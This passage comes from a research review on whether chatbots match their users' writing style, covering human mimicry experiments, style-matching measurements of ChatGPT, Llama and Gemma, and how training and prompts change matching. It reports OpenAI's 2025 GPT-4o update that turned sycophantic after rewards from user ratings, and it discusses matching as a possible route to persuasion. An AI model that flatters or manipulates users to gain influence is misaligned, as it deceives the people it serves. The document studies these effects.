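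Participants then played six rounds of an investment game. In each round they received 40 credits and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by between 1.5 and 2.3 and divided it between the two players. A generous contribution showed a willingness to cooperate. Finally, participants answered questions about the partner and the interaction on nine-point scales, including the two questions that Chartrand and Bargh used in 1999.

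The first experiment found no benefit from copying. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues wondered whether the partner had been too anonymous, so in the second experiment the participant and the program exchanged introductions first. The program's introduction listed dancing, Indian food and Berlin as things it liked, and included a few typos to make it look human. Copying still made no significant difference.

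| Experiment | Measure | Partner used the same word | Partner used the other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (155 people) | Rating of partner (1 to 9) | 5.60 | 5.57 |
| | Rating of interaction (1 to 9) | 6.15 | 6.27 |
| | Credits invested (out of 40) | 25.94 | 25.48 |
| Second (147 people) | Rating of partner (1 to 9) | 6.10 | 6.03 |
| | Rating of interaction (1 to 9) | 6.75 | 6.56 |
| | Credits invested (out of 40) | 25.79 | 26.89 |

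This is a strong null result for two reasons. The researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance, so they could not choose a favorable measure afterwards. The comparison should also have exaggerated any benefit, because a partner who never uses your word is odder than one who sometimes does. Combining the two experiments gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.3 points for the benefit to the partner's rating. A small benefit is still possible, but it would be no larger than the largest plausible benefit from copying movements.

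Lelonkiewicz had already run two laboratory experiments with the same task for a doctoral thesis. In the first, participants whose words were copied rated the interaction 0.61 standard deviations higher but did not cooperate more. In the second, they cooperated more but did not rate the interaction higher. Neither benefit appeared in both experiments, which is common with chance findings.

The main objection to the 2021 experiments is that they barely resembled conversations. The partner copied only ten nouns, and a longer exchange might have an effect that these experiments did not find. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues also suggest that participants may not have felt that they were dealing with anyone because they were sitting alone at a screen, though chatbot users usually do the same.

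Experiments on copied grammar come closer to style. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues describe two pairs of these experiments, and the results are no more consistent. Lotte Schoot and colleagues found in one experiment that people liked a partner less for copying their sentence structure, but found no reliable effect in the next. Another laboratory found that native speakers spent longer helping a confederate who had copied their grammar, although its earlier study with the same method had found no such effect.

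### Whether repeating an order just shows that it was understood

Copying may have worked in the restaurant but not in the picture task because it showed diners that the waitress had understood them. A diner who asks for a burger without onions and hears "a burger without onions" knows the order is right. Customers may therefore have been tipping for good service rather than for similarity. In the picture task, hearing "rubber" instead of "eraser" caused no confusion, so repeating the same word didn't make the meaning any clearer.

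Van Baaren tested this explanation in Dutch restaurants. Waitresses repeated some orders exactly and paraphrased or merely acknowledged others, in one case by writing the order down in front of the customers. Exact repetition still brought the largest tips. The written order is a weak comparison because it doesn't show customers that the waitress heard them correctly. A paraphrase is a better comparison because it shows understanding at least as well as repetition does. But a simple order, such as two colas, is hard to paraphrase naturally, and an awkward paraphrase could reduce the tip.

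Experiments at a currency exchange office give some support to each side. *The Echo Effect* (Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues, 2014) found that customers were more helpful after a staff member repeated their words, whether or not the words were in the same order. This fits the idea that customers want to know the details are right. But repetition also had a stronger effect than ordinary dialogue, which should have shown attention too. *The Conversational Chameleon* (Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues, 2016) found that people complied more with a request after either copying or dialogue, so some of the benefit comes from being spoken to at all.

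Being understood probably explains much of the effect in these field experiments, though not necessarily all of it. The passers-by were giving directions, and a stranger who repeated the directions had evidently understood them. A chatbot that repeats a user's request before answering might well earn the same goodwill, but using articles such as "the" and "a" at the same rate as the user doesn't show that it has understood anything.

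### Function words and rapport

Researchers who study function words have mostly measured matching that happened naturally, then looked at whether the conversation went well. In one of the first such studies, *Linguistic Style Matching in Social Interaction*, Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) analyzed chat-room conversations between students and the Watergate tapes of President Nixon talking to his aides. People matched each other's style both from one turn to the next and over whole conversations. But the amount of matching was unrelated to how good the participants or outside judges thought the conversation was. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker concluded that matching is a sign of engagement rather than rapport; two people in a furious argument also pay close attention to each other.

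The evidence from romance is more encouraging but limited. The well-known speed-dating result came from transcripts of 40 four-minute dates. Both people wanted to meet again after six of the 18 dates with LSM scores above the median (33.3%), compared with two of the other 22 (9.1%). The same researchers also collected ten days of instant messages from 86 couples. Three months later, 76.7% of the couples with above-median scores were still together, compared with 53.5% of the others. However, couples with higher scores were not noticeably more satisfied, and speed daters with higher scores did not feel more alike.

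A larger study of speed dating, however, found no evidence that language style was related to interest in a partner. Mohammad Vali Samani examined 174 transcripts for the study, a 2020 thesis titled *Linguistic Signaling in Speed-Dates*.

Results from text chat are just as mixed. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues cite work by Lauren Scissors and colleagues in which people who used similar language cooperated more often. Muir and colleagues review a later text-chat study in which Scissors's group linked trust to matching on positive emotion words. The group's results for these words were not always reliable, though, and matching on negative emotion words did not help. So what people say may matter more than how closely they match. Muir and colleagues also cite a 2014 study of negotiations by instant message, in which pairs with higher LSM scores were less likely to reach an agreement in time.

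In the study's own negotiations, language style matching (LSM) scores did not predict the points pairs earned or their rapport, trust or liking. The scores rose only from 0.73 to 0.75 when one partner was trying to copy the other, but reached 0.82 when both were. But an earlier study by the same group, *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon* (2016), found that people felt more rapport with a less powerful partner who adapted to them more.

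### Why a correlation does not settle the matter

Even a reliable correlation would not show that matching makes people like each other, because liking can also produce matching. Someone who enjoys a date listens closely and picks up the other person's phrasing. The University of Texas at Austin's *What Mimicking One's Language Style May Mean About the Relationship* (2010) reports that Pennebaker and Molly Ireland found that couples match each other more during the happier periods of their relationship. It is at least as plausible that the happiness caused the matching as the reverse.

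Matching can also increase when a relationship is going badly. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people copied the sentence structure of an annoyed partner more than that of a patient one. In another, children copied a partner's words more after being ostracized. People may be trying to repair the relationship. If so, a high matching score could come from either a good conversation or a tense one, which might help explain why the correlations are so inconsistent.

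Doyle and colleagues raised a third possibility about the speed daters, that the two people were alike before they met. Ireland's doctoral dissertation, *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking*, compared convergence during a conversation with prior similarity and with how typical each person's style was. In four-minute conversations in person, both men and women were more interested in partners with whom their language converged, but in eight-minute online chats only men were.

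These results make it less likely that prior similarity explains everything, but they can't show whether the interest or the convergence came first. To find that out, researchers have to decide who gets a matching partner, as Lelonkiewicz and colleagues did.

### From tips to opinions

Hardly any of this research measured whether people changed their minds. Even a recruiter who agrees to a higher salary may not believe that the candidate deserves it.

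Two studies that Muir and colleagues cite come closer to measuring persuasion, but both are correlational. In one, police interrogations with higher LSM scores more often ended in a confession. A suspect who has decided to talk will probably engage more with the questions, and this alone could raise the score. In the other, US presidential candidates who matched their opponent's style in debates tended to improve in the polls. But they were matching their opponents, not the voters, so this isn't evidence that being matched persuades people. The correlation could also arise because candidates who answer their opponent's points directly both match more and impress the audience.

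The human evidence therefore gives only weak support to the claim that a chatbot could change opinions by matching its users' style. Repeating people's words quite likely makes them a little more willing to do a small favor, especially when the repetition also shows that someone has understood them. But these experiments did not test whether matching function words has the same effect, or whether such matching changes beliefs.

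## How far language models match their users

Language models seem to adjust their style to the person they are talking to. The evidence that they adjust at all is fairly strong, because several research teams have found it using different methods. The evidence on how much they adjust is much weaker, because part of what looks like matching comes from the model answering the user's question. Even after adjusting, language models match their users' style much less than two people in conversation usually match each other's.

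### Sixteen models in other people's conversations

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had language models read the first five turns of existing conversations and then write one speaker's lines for the rest. The conversations came from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues for learners of English. They tested sixteen models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. Half were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to act as assistants.

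The advantage of this design is that every model reply can be compared with a human one. The researchers measured how closely the model's reply resembled the line before it, then did the same for the original human reply and for a random line from the same collection. If the model's reply scores higher than the random line, the model has adapted to the conversation, if only to its topic. If it also scores higher than the human reply, the model has overconverged, meaning it matched the other party more than people do in comparable conversations.

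Sixteen models and three collections gave 48 cases. The table shows how many passed each test by a statistically significant margin.

| Feature | Closer than a random line | Closer than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 39 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Share of words repeated | 41 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Names repeated | 48 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Function words, depending on the class | 18 to 42 of 48 | 5 to 27 of 48 |

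The models nearly always adapted to the other speaker, and they usually repeated more of that speaker's words than people did. They exceeded people much less often in matching function words. Instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the chatbots people use, generally matched less than base models. The instruction-tuned Gemma models matched less than people on several word classes.

Some of the overconvergence was also accidental. The largest base Llama model used fewer quantifiers, such as "some", than people did, and it left them out about as often whether or not the previous line contained one. Blevins and colleagues used the LSM formula, which counts a shared absence as a match, so a model that rarely uses quantifiers appears to match lines that have none.

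### Real ChatGPT conversations

Because people don't usually ask a chatbot to finish a stranger's conversation, Blevins turned to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and used the coordination score, which measures how much more likely a reply is to contain a feature when the message before it does.

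In English, ChatGPT scored an average of 0.068 on function words, compared with 0.035 for its users. On a hundred common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users scored 0.141. People talking to each other scored about the same as ChatGPT's users, averaging 0.036 on function words and 0.132 on nouns in everyday dialogues, and about 0.02 and 0.10 in an online technical support forum.

ChatGPT also scored higher than its users in the other seven languages. Its average on function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, and was roughly two to three times the users' average in every language. (The Italian figure is hard to compare with the others because the Italian dictionary covered only five of the nine word classes.)

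### Other measurements suggest too little matching

Durandard and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, partly from the same data. They took 29,037 English conversations from WildChat, pooled each side's words and calculated LSM scores. ChatGPT averaged 0.68 with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In another 23,411 conversations from LMSYS, which covers 25 models, averages ranged from 0.63 for an early Llama model to 0.72 for Claude 2. Every model fell well short of the usual human range, which starts at about 0.83.

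Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Scores were higher, at around 0.80, when the researchers asked about eleven models to continue 571 excerpts from novels, but that is still at the low end of what people score.

Blevins and Durandard's group both studied WildChat, so their disagreement can't be mainly about which models or users they chose.

### How both findings can be true

The two scores measure different things, so a chatbot can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a user sends ten messages of 20 words. Five contain four personal pronouns each and the other five contain none, so pronouns make up 10% of the user's words. A chatbot sends ten replies of 100 words, and a friend sends ten of 20 words. Each of the chatbot's replies contains either five personal pronouns or none, and each of the friend's contains either three or none.

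| | Chatbot | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a pronoun when the user's message has one | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Replies with a pronoun when the user's message has none | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Pronouns as a share of all words | 3% | 9% |
| LSM score for pronouns | 1 − 7/13 = 0.46 | 1 − 1/19 = 0.95 |
| Coordination score for pronouns | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |

The friend sounds a lot like the user but doesn't adapt at all. The chatbot adapts strongly, but its style is so impersonal that its overall rate stays far from the user's. It becomes a little more personal when the user does, but never as personal as the user.

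Real chatbots, like the one in the table, have a recognizable register that is more formal and less personal than most people's. In an experiment described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a language model had about half as many pronouns as essays that people wrote alone, and 14% more nouns. Chatbots also write much longer messages than their users do. In one sample of conversations with GPT-4o, the median user message was 18 tokens (words or parts of words) and the median reply was 271.

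The low LSM scores may also be partly an artefact, because people paste code and foreign text into chatbots, which distorts the counts, and because the human range comes from other kinds of conversation. A fairer test would compare the chatbot with a person who answers the same requests at the same length. The experiment with the sixteen models came closer to this, and in it instruction-tuned Llama models scored roughly the same as people on the LSM formula for most function words.

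### Which measure matters for persuasion

The coordination score is more relevant than the LSM score to the worry that chatbots gain influence by copying each user. In the experiments on human mimicry, researchers varied whether a partner responded to what the participant had just said or done. The coordination score measures that kind of response, while a high LSM score may reflect only similar habits.

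The language style matching (LSM) score would matter more if people trusted whoever sounds like them, whether or not the other party adapted. In that case, chatbots would be at a disadvantage because their usual style is very different from most users'.

The ideal measure would show how much closer a reply is to its own user's style than to other users' styles. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) came close to this in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, using 1,319 English conversations between WildChat users and GPT-4o. They compared the rates of ten classes of function word in each reply with those in the user's previous message and in a message from a random user in another conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies were 0.068 closer to the model's own user than to the random user. Likewise, users' messages were 0.037 closer to their own chatbot's replies than to replies from other conversations.

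Blevins's figure is also 0.068, but this is a coincidence because the two scores have different units. In both studies, though, the model appears to adapt about twice as much as the user. The gap is modest, given that similarity in these conversations was typically around 0.55.

### Whether the chatbot is only answering the question

ChatGPT's score of 0.442 on nouns may reflect staying on topic rather than copying the user's style, since a reply about heat pumps has to mention heat pumps. To address this, Blevins kept only nouns that have a synonym, so that the writer had a choice of words. But the list includes "code", "function" and "story". If a user asks why a function in their program fails, it would be odd to call it a "routine" in the reply.

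The noun score is poor evidence of style matching. People who answer questions about computers are under the same pressure to repeat nouns as ChatGPT, and they scored only about 0.10, but this doesn't answer the sceptic because the messages in the technical support forum were short. Going by the totals that Blevins gives, they averaged about 20 tokens, compared with about 210 in the English WildChat sample. A one-line message leaves much less room to repeat a noun than ChatGPT's several paragraphs.

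Negations raise the same problem. If someone asks why their code doesn't run, the reply will probably mention something else it doesn't do. The table gives Blevins's English scores for each class of function word, based on the person asking for help in the technical support forum. The last row leaves out negations.

| Word class | ChatGPT | Its users | Everyday dialogues | Technical support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
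| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.012 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.086 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Quantifiers | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| Adverbs | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Impersonal pronouns | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| Articles | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Conjunctions | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Prepositions | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
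| Average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Average without negations | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

If negations are left out, ChatGPT's lead over the everyday dialogues shrinks from 0.032 to 0.009. On articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers, the people in those dialogues matched each other more than ChatGPT matched its users. Its largest remaining lead is on personal pronouns, which depend on content as well as style. A user who writes about "my landlord" will get a reply about "your landlord", but a reply to a question about the boiling point of ethanol probably won't contain a personal pronoun.

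However, the question being asked can't explain all of the matching. ChatGPT scored higher than its users on every class of words, including articles and prepositions, which depend much less on the question. Its scores on these common words may be too low, because its long replies run into the score's ceiling.

A reply can also repeat a sentence pattern without repeating any words. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) reanalyzed the sixteen models' replies in the everyday dialogues. It broke each line into small grammatical patterns, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun, and counted how many reappeared in the reply. The eight instruction-tuned models reused 19% to 26% of the patterns, and each reused more than the people whose lines it had replaced.

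But the instruction-tuned models' replies also contained more grammatical patterns, which gave them more chances to overlap with any text. They overlapped more than base models' replies did with unrelated lines from other conversations. When Eberstadt held the number of patterns in the reply constant, five of the eight instruction-tuned models still reused more patterns than people did, with the odds of reuse 18% to 69% higher. The other three, all Gemma models, did not differ detectably from people. Topic is a weaker explanation for this result, because the human replies answered the same lines. The main limitation is that the researchers who generated the replies cut them off at 40 tokens, far shorter than a typical chatbot answer.

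Chat models probably adapt their style about as much as people do, or somewhat more. The evidence doesn't support the claim that they adapt at twice the human rate.

### Whether matching grows during a conversation

Most of the evidence suggests that chatbots don't gradually pick up their users' style during a conversation. If they did, they might become more influential the longer they talked. Durandard and colleagues found that LSM scores fell slightly after the first exchange and then stayed level. Blevins found no consistent trend across the eight languages.

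Chen and colleagues found the same pattern and measured it more precisely. GPT-4o's first reply was 0.171 closer to its own user's style than to a stranger's. The gap then fell to about 0.068 and stayed there for the next ten replies. Most of the adaptation evidently happens in the first reply, though that reply may also match more closely because the opening message determines more of its content.

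*Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* appears to contradict this. In it, Chang and Wang analyzed conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They report that style converged over time in 58 of the 98 word categories with significant results. But they counted a category as converging if its trend was higher than the average trend across categories. Even if similarity fell in every category, those where it fell more slowly than average would count as converging. Their figure therefore can't show that users and models grew more alike.

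Sentence structure doesn't seem to converge much either. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how complex each side's sentences were in 7,850 long English conversations from LMSYS. On their main score, the gap between user and model narrowed from start to finish in 41% of conversations, compared with 47% when they shuffled the turns. Real conversations therefore converged less often than chance would predict.

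By contrast, the gap narrowed in 76% of 50 German conversations in which one person explained a board game to others, compared with 48% after shuffling. But everyday English conversations between people looked much like the chatbot ones, at 39% and 48%, so the lack of convergence isn't unique to chatbots. Wang and colleagues found convergence with chatbots in a test that combined four measures of complexity, but that test can count one side's deeper sentences as matching the other side's longer ones, a similarity users would probably not notice.

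*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract covering 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, suggests that style and meaning can also move in opposite directions. The user and the AI became closer in meaning in about 77% of the conversations, but their language grew further apart in about 57%. The adaptation that did occur came mainly from the AI. This is consistent with a chatbot that follows its user's subject closely but keeps its own way of writing.

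### Whether users match the chatbot

Users also adapt to chatbots, which can raise an LSM score even if the chatbot hasn't changed its style. Blevins's coordination scores suggest that people match ChatGPT about as much as they match each other.

Chen and colleagues found that users, unlike the model, slowly moved closer to their partner's style over a conversation. The change was tiny, about 0.004 per turn, and similarity rose in barely half of the conversations. The change came entirely from words like "I" and "you". GPT-4o rarely uses "I", and its users gradually used it less. But people in recorded telephone calls also said "I" less as they talked, so the users may have been focusing on the task rather than imitating the chatbot.

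People's beliefs about their partner may also affect how much they match. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a spoken experiment in which people copied a partner's sentence structure less when they thought the partner was artificial, although the partner was the same person throughout. Some earlier experiments found more matching with computers, but the participants thought those computers were unsophisticated and may have been trying to help the computers understand. In *Human Alignment*, people played a game in which they had to agree on a word with either a language model or another person. They adapted differently to the two, and their beliefs about their partner changed the result.

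### Newer models

All of these measurements come from older models. The ChatGPT conversations used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the replies written into existing dialogues came from Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The experiments with base and instruction-tuned models show that training can change how much a model matches its user, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both released in 2025. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had models play pairs of characters such as a school principal and a teacher. They measured how principals talked to other principals, and teachers to other teachers. They then checked, for eight classes of function word, whether each character moved closer to the other role's usual rate than to its own. Llama,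 Qwen and Phi models did so on six or seven of the eight classes, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did so on about four, the number expected by chance.

Newer models may match less, but Vijjini and colleagues ran the two GPT models through different simulation software from the others, which alone might account for the gap. No real users took part, and a model playing a headteacher may behave quite differently from a chatbot helping someone with their tax return. None of the studies measured a model released in 2026, so today's chatbots could match their users more or less than these results suggest.

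## Why models match, and how matching can be increased or reduced

Language models match their users partly because they learn to write by continuing text, and most text stays in the style it began in. Training a model to be an assistant weakens this tendency in some ways, and developers can strengthen or weaken it with a line of instructions. There is good evidence that models pick up style from the text they are given. There is no direct evidence on whether training on users' ratings also rewards models for sounding like the user, which would be more worrying.

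### Predicting the next word

Developers train a base model on a huge collection of documents to predict each word from the words before it. If a document begins "hey so i'm thinking about getting a heat pump", the next line is probably casual and in lower case too. A model that predicts well therefore has to pick up style as well as subject. Blevins and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that this is the main source of matching, since many documents have a single author and keep one style throughout.

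There is better evidence that models show something like priming. Someone who has just read "the installer sent the buyer a quote" is more likely to write "the bank gave the couple a loan" than "the bank gave a loan to the couple". Psychologists call this structural priming, and it occurs in people even when the first sentence is nonsense, such as "the waitress brunks the book to the monk". *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), by Arabella Sinclair and colleagues, uses this method to study whether language models also represent structure separately from meaning.

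*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) found that priming in models was stronger when the first sentence contained rarer elements and when the two sentences shared words. Rarity also strengthens priming in people. Eberstadt found a similar pattern in all sixteen Llama and Gemma models, including the smallest base models, so it seems to arise before any training as an assistant. But rare constructions may also be tied to particular topics, which would make a model repeat them because of the topic rather than priming.

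The effect can last well beyond the next sentence. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different writing styles and paired them up to discuss what makes a day good. They then took grammatical patterns that one copy used late in a conversation and checked whether its partner had used them earlier. The odds were about 22% higher than when they checked the early part of an unrelated conversation. In telephone calls between people the figure was about 26%, a difference well within the margin of error. Kandra and colleagues suggest that a model can do this because it has access to the exact text of the whole conversation, while priming in people usually fades quickly.

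In another 506 conversations between the same two copies, their grammar grew steadily more alike. This seems to conflict with the studies of real users, in which matching mostly did not grow. But the copies may not have been adapting to each other, because each had started with an instruction to write in a particular style. If those instructions gradually had less effect, both copies would have drifted back towards GPT-4o's usual style and become more alike anyway. The comparison with unrelated conversations doesn't have this problem.

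Next-word prediction also limits matching, because the best guide to how someone will write next is usually how they have written so far. Blevins and colleagues compared each model's first line with the five lines before it. On most measures, the line was closer to the earlier lines of the character the model was playing than to the other character's, and the same was true for people.

A chatbot's own earlier replies presumably influence its style in the same way. At the typical message lengths in the GPT-4o conversations described earlier, the chatbot wrote more than nine-tenths of the text. This might explain why GPT-4o matched its users most closely in its first reply, though nobody seems to have tested this.

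### Training a model to be an assistant

Instruction tuning, the further training on requests and good answers that turns a base model into an assistant, generally reduced matching in the sixteen models but made them more likely to repeat proper nouns. Blevins and colleagues think tuning reduces matching because base training rewards a model for fitting in with the text so far, while tuning encourages it to add something new. Proper nouns are an exception because a helpful answer usually names whatever the question was about.

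One example shows how adding something new can reduce matching. A shop assistant points out the shelf with the over-the-counter medicine. The largest base Gemma model replied "Thank you", while the tuned version replied "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The tuned reply keeps the conversation going, but it adds a conjunction, "and", that the shop assistant's line lacked. The tuned model generally used more conjunctions than the base model or the people whose lines it replaced. A model with a strong style of its own will match less, whoever it is talking to.

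Tuned models reuse more of the other speaker's grammatical patterns than base models do, but only because their replies contain more patterns. Once Eberstadt adjusted for that, the odds that a tuned model would reuse a given pattern were about 40% lower than for a base model. The tuned model's replies were closer in meaning to the previous line than the base model's in all eight pairs of models, but closer in wording in only four. So tuning seems to make a model follow the user's topic more closely and the user's style less closely.

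The size of a model matters much less. In the study by Blevins and colleagues, larger models matched slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Durandard and colleagues had models continue excerpts from novels. A mid-sized Llama 2 model had the highest average LSM score, at 0.82, and the largest Llama 3 model had the lowest, at 0.77. The researchers suggest that larger tuned models may have a stronger style of their own. That is plausible, but the two models also differed in generation and training.

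### Training on what people like

Developers usually train chatbots on people's preferences as well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes several responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals cover many things, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. If people prefer replies that sound like them, this process could teach a model to match its users even though no developer intended it.

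Eberstadt raises the possibility that raters or users reward matched style, citing research that people think better of others who seem similar to them. None of the studies discussed here tests this, and Eberstadt could not tell which part of training produced the patterns in the sixteen models.

The nearest evidence on whether user ratings encourage style matching is about models agreeing with users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A small trial before the release had suggested that users liked the new model. So ratings can probably encourage flattery unintentionally. They might encourage style matching in the same way, but hardly anyone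 notices how often a reply uses words like "the" and "a", whereas praise is easy to notice and enjoy.

Feedback can also change a chatbot's style for all users at once. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an announcement that the company had made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", because users found it too formal. This would bring GPT-5's style closer to that of its chattier users but further from that of its more formal ones, so it isn't style matching.

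Tuned models match less than base models, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that preference training strongly rewards matching, because tuning has several stages and preference training could have restored some of the matching that an earlier stage removed. Researchers could test this by comparing the same model before and after preference training. They could also show people pairs of replies with the same content and see whether they choose the one closer to their own style.

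### Instructions, settings and memory

A developer can also tell a chatbot to match its users' style, usually in the system prompt. The model receives these instructions before the conversation starts, and users normally don't see them.

OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to match its users' style. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, compared the system prompts from before and after the company's first attempt to fix a sycophantic update. The earlier one included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The replacement told the model to "engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and to avoid flattery. Someone known for extracting hidden prompts supplied the text, but OpenAI later discussed the line about the user's vibe, which suggests it was genuine.

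Willison reports that, according to OpenAI, the instruction telling ChatGPT to match its users did not cause its sycophancy, although an OpenAI employee had at first blamed the system prompt. He adds that other observers had seen the instruction in the prompt long before the sycophancy began. OpenAI used the new prompt as a stopgap while it restored the previous model.

The episode does show that OpenAI deliberately instructed ChatGPT to match its users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the instruction changed its replies. The WildChat studies can't show this, because their conversations took place on a separate service that probably did not use ChatGPT's system prompt. In May 2025, OpenAI said it was researching mirroring but had not yet added this work to its pre-release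 model checks.

OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, restrict changes in content more clearly than changes in style. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes them as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) requires that the facts in an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question, and that the model not change its position just to agree with the user.

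Style is more flexible. In the April version, OpenAI (2025) let users override many default behaviors implicitly, through the context or their past conversations. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate voice doesn't need to add that swearing is allowed. By the same principle, a model could reasonably take a casual message as a cue for a casual reply.

Users can also set the style themselves, in which case they know why the replies are written that way. ChatGPT lets them write custom instructions for its replies, and iClarified's *OpenAI Adds Granular Personality and Tone Controls to ChatGPT* (2025) describes menus for adjusting its warmth, enthusiasm, and use of headers and lists.

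Memory is a less obvious cause of matching. *ChatGPT 4o System Prompt* (Zei33, 2026), an unofficial copy of a ChatGPT prompt from September 2025 posted online, includes a tool for saving information between conversations so that replies can be more personal. If the tool saved a note that someone prefers chatty replies, the next conversation would start in that style before the user had typed much.

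A saved preference would raise the LSM score but not necessarily the coordination score. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. There seems to be no similar evidence about memory and style.

### Making a chatbot match more

To make a chatbot sound more like a particular person, a user can give it samples of that person's writing and ask it to write the same way. This deliberately uses the model's tendency to continue in a given style. Durandard and colleagues tested three other methods on a small Llama 3 model, using 300 prompts from WildChat, novels, and UltraChat, a set of artificial conversations.

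Two of the methods changed only the instructions. One told the model to be sensitive, empathetic and supportive, because people with these traits tend to match others more. The other explained how the LSM score works and asked for the highest score possible.

The third method changed the model's choice of words directly. Before a language model writes each word, it calculates how likely every possible next word is. The researchers' program tracked how often the reply had used each class of function word and compared this with a target. It then raised the probability of words from underused classes and lowered it for overused ones. If the target for articles is 5% and they make up 9% of the reply so far, "the" and "a" become less likely for a while. This method requires access to the model's internal calculations, but not retraining.

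The table gives the average LSM scores. The last column is the average percentage gain across all the prompts.

| Method | WildChat | UltraChat | Novels | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.564 | 0.574 | 0.791 | |
| Supportive persona | 0.598 | 0.603 | 0.796 | 6.2% |
| Explaining the score | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.791 | 7.3% |
| Adjusting word probabilities | 0.611 | 0.667 | 0.853 | 13.2% |

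Adjusting the probabilities worked best, but the gain on real users' messages was modest. Even then the average score was only 0.611, far below the usual range for human conversation. The researchers used another language model to check that the replies were still fluent, but that check can't show whether users would find them more familiar or more pleasant. The supportive persona would be a poor choice for an experiment on persuasion, because it makes the chatbot warmer as well as changing its style.

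A developer can also personalise the style by fitting it to a description of the reader instead of to the reader's own writing, though the result may sound nothing like the reader. In *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to persuade someone with a particular personality trait about topics such as the death penalty. When the prompt described a conscientious reader, for example, models tended to use more words about achievement.

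### Matching less, and keeping a stable persona

A chatbot that copies every change in its user's style may seem to have no character of its own. *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) examines this trade-off using conversations between 162 people and Kagami, a companion chatbot. It measures synchrony, which is how closely the chatbot's style fits the user's latest message, and stability, which is how closely it fits the chatbot's own previous reply. The scores combine eight features, including formality, sentence length and the share of function words.

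In one of Brandt's examples, a user opens with a formal question and then writes "lol ok nvm. u good?" A chatbot that fully copies the user's style replies "yo im good!" and continues in slang. A more restrained one replies "Haha, of course" and continues in ordinary English. It moves only part of the way towards the user's style at each turn, with a limit on how far it can move at once.

In a simulation, this restraint raised stability from 0.542 to 0.878 and lowered synchrony from 1 to 0.829. The share of turns in which the chatbot switched between formal, neutral and informal language fell from 25% to 9%. The simulation calculated what style each reply should have but did not write any replies. When Brandt had GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 write them for 25 conversations, restraint raised stability by 0.13 and 0.16 respectively, less than half as much as in the simulation. Synchrony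 fell by 0.08 with both models.

The synchrony score also probably understates how much restraint reduces matching. It compares the directions in which the chatbot and the user differ from the chatbot's average style, but not how far they differ from it. A chatbot that becomes slightly casual with a very casual user can therefore score as highly as one that copies the user completely.

The simplest way to reduce matching is to tell the chatbot to keep its own style, as Brandt did for a comparison group. The simulation assumes that such a chatbot's style never changes, so it can't show how well this works. A real model still receives the user's messages as input, so some priming probably remains. Adjusting word probabilities might reduce matching further. A developer could set the target to the chatbot's own average rates instead of the user's, which would pull every reply back towards the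 chatbot's usual style.

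## Whether people like and trust a chatbot more when it matches them

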